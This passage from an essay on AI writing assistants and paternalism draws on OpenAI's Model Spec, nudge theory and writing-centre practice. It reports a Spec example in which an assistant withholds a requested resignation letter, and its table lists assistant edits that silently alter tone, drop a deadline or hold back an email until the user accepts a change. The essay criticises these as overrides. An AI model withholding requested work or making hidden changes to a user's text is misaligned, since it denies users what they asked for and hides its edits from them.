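In a less restrained example from the 2025 Spec, a user who is quitting tomorrow asks for a resignation letter that is professional but shows frustration over missed promotions. The approved answer withholds the letter and reminds the user of an earlier wish to save for a home. OpenAI marks an answer that simply supplies the letter as a violation. By Dworkin's conditions, the approved answer is mildly paternalistic, since the model withholds what the user asked for, without consent and for the user's own good. A defender could reply that the delay lasts only until the user's next message, and that a friend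 would say the same thing. But a friend could also raise the concern while providing the letter, so the user wouldn't have to ask twice.

### Nudges and defaults

Some edits influence the wording but leave the final choice to the writer. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge* popularized the idea of a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented so that people predictably choose differently, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. Automatic enrolment in a pension is the usual example, because employees can leave but most stay. Google's warnings were a nudge, and so is a rewrite with a button to restore the original.

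Thaler and Sunstein argue that somebody has to choose the default, so it may as well be one that helps people. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in 2010 that, unlike giving people reasons, many nudges exploit flaws in how people decide, such as inertia, and so reduce their control over their own choices.

The argument that a default is unavoidable has some force when an assistant writes a whole draft, since there is no earlier version to keep. It is much weaker for edits, where the assistant can keep the writer's own words. The choice of default matters a great deal because people in the Japanese and American email experiment kept about nine tenths of whatever draft they received.

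### One overdue invoice

Suppose Nadia, a freelance designer, writes to a client:

> Hi Tom, invoice 41 is six weeks overdue. Please pay it by Friday. I wont start the new job until you do. Nadia

She asks an assistant to check the email for mistakes. Here are six things it might do:

| What the assistant does | Advice or override? |
|---|---|
| Changes "wont" to "won't" | Neither. Nadia asked for it. |
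| Leaves the last sentence alone but comments that Tom may read it as a threat | Advice. She gets a reason and keeps her words. |
| Changes the sentence to "I'll start the new job as soon as it's paid", marks the change and offers to undo it | A nudge. She can refuse, but has to act to get her own words back. |
| Makes the same change without marking it | Override. She didn't ask for a new tone and may not notice it. |
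| Changes "by Friday" to "when you get a chance" without marking it | Override, and a more serious one, because she also loses her deadline. |
| Marks every change but won't return the email until she accepts a softer ending | Override, although she can see everything. |

An edit counts as advice if Nadia can see it and can easily keep her own words. The edit in the last row doesn't count, because she can see it but can't easily keep her own words.

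Which changes are acceptable also depends on what she asked for. If she had asked for a friendlier email, the softer last sentence would be fine, whether or not the assistant marked the change. Dropping the deadline would still be wrong, because a friendly email can include one. If she had written "say whatever gets me paid", she would have left the tone, and possibly the deadline, to the assistant. Even then, the assistant should tell her if it removed her refusal to start the new job, since Tom may hold her to the version he receives.

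This case is harder than some of the examples OpenAI uses to teach its models. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples in the Spec, several considerations already support the same answer, so neither the model nor the reader learns what to do when considerations conflict. They conflict over Nadia's last sentence. A softer version might get her paid sooner, but she may be tired of being soft with Tom.

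### Advising without rewriting

University writing centres, where tutors help students with drafts, have argued about this line for decades. Stephen North wrote in 1984 that their job was "to produce better writers, not better writing". In 1991 Jeff Brooks described a method based on this principle. The tutor sits beside the student without touching the paper, and the student reads the draft aloud and makes every change. A tutor using this method might ask Nadia what she will do if Tom can't pay by Friday, then wait while she works out what the email should say.

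The approach keeps the writer in charge, but it can fail those who most need help. In a 1988 essay about Black children in American schools, the educator Lisa Delpit argued that teachers who leave the rules of the dominant culture unstated favour children who learned them at home. The same could be true of writing advice. If Meera doesn't know how "do the needful" sounds in London, asking her how she thinks it sounds won't help her. Linda Shamoon and Deborah Burns argued in 1995 that tutors should sometimes demonstrate, noting that musicians learn a great deal by watching a master play.

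Students also visit a writing centre to learn, while most people who paste an email into an assistant want to send it. Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants a piece of code without a lesson in how to write it. An assistant could follow the writing centres' approach for users who have said they want to improve, and give the others a finished email. In either case, it can explain a concern about tone before changing the sentence, as the tutors do.

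### Asking, showing and preserving

An assistant that doesn't know the audience or purpose can ask. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec says the decision to ask should depend on how much a wrong guess would matter and how annoying a question would be. If a user wants a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should ask whether to make it romantic or funny, because a generic card would be of little use. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean Rochester, New York, and tell them so.

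Sam's email falls between the two. A wrong guess could puzzle Dana, but few people will answer a long list of questions about an email asking for two days off. OpenAI suggests asking and starting work at the same time where possible. The assistant could return a lightly edited email with one question, such as whether Sam and Dana are usually this informal, and revise it only if Sam answers.

Showing each change also has a drawback. In its rules for agents, which act on a user's behalf, OpenAI warns that constant requests for confirmation may train people to approve everything. Forty coloured marks on a page could have the same effect. This is another reason to separate corrections from optional changes, and to hold back any change to tone, certainty or a factual claim until the writer agrees. A general notice about the model's values is easier to provide, but in the autocomplete experiment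 it mainly led people to use fewer suggestions, and it wouldn't show Nadia that the edited text no longer includes her deadline.

Preserving the writer's words by default requires the least effort from the writer, but models only partly follow instructions to do this, as the trials with regional phrases showed. Ordinary software could enforce the rule more strictly by comparing the two versions after each rewrite and restoring any sentence that the request gave no reason to change. However, it would sometimes misjudge what the request covered.

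### Guessing a writer's culture

An assistant could also adapt to the user's culture, which would answer the complaint that everyone gets the same manners. But it would first have to identify that culture, and names and locations, though easy to obtain, are often misleading. A woman called Haruka may have grown up in Chicago, and someone in Pune may work for a German firm with its own habits. If the assistant makes Haruka's email apologetic because of her name, it has stereotyped her, and she may feel that she is being treated as a foreigner.

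OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives a small example of the same mistake, which is calling a nurse "her" when a user asks what to ask the nurse before a procedure. But OpenAI does want models to consider the language a person uses. An American who asks whether all lives matter may need to know about the slogan's political history, while the model can simply answer yes to someone who asks in Korean.

The language a user writes in is better evidence about manners than their surname, since they chose the language for this conversation, but it is still weak evidence. Some of the American employees preferred the more deferential email draft, and telling Sarvam-M that its users were Indian hardly changed its style.

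Users can speak for themselves, so the assistant could ask Haruka, "How do you two usually write to each other?" This is more useful than asking "What is your culture?" because it addresses how she writes to this particular manager without making assumptions about Japan. She could also paste in an earlier email, or decline to answer and have the assistant keep her wording.

Asking users has limits, because a new employee may not know how a manager likes people to write, and users don't want to answer the same question repeatedly. An assistant can remember the answers, but it may then apply what it learned about one reader to another. Mowshowitz reports that the new Spec tells models to use such context without overgeneralizing from it or overriding the details of a request, and to work it in silently or naturally where possible. A model can reasonably remember that someone is vegetarian without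 mentioning it, but for tone, it would be better to show Haruka the stored note, "formal with her manager, casual with her team", so that she can correct it if it is wrong or her manager changes.
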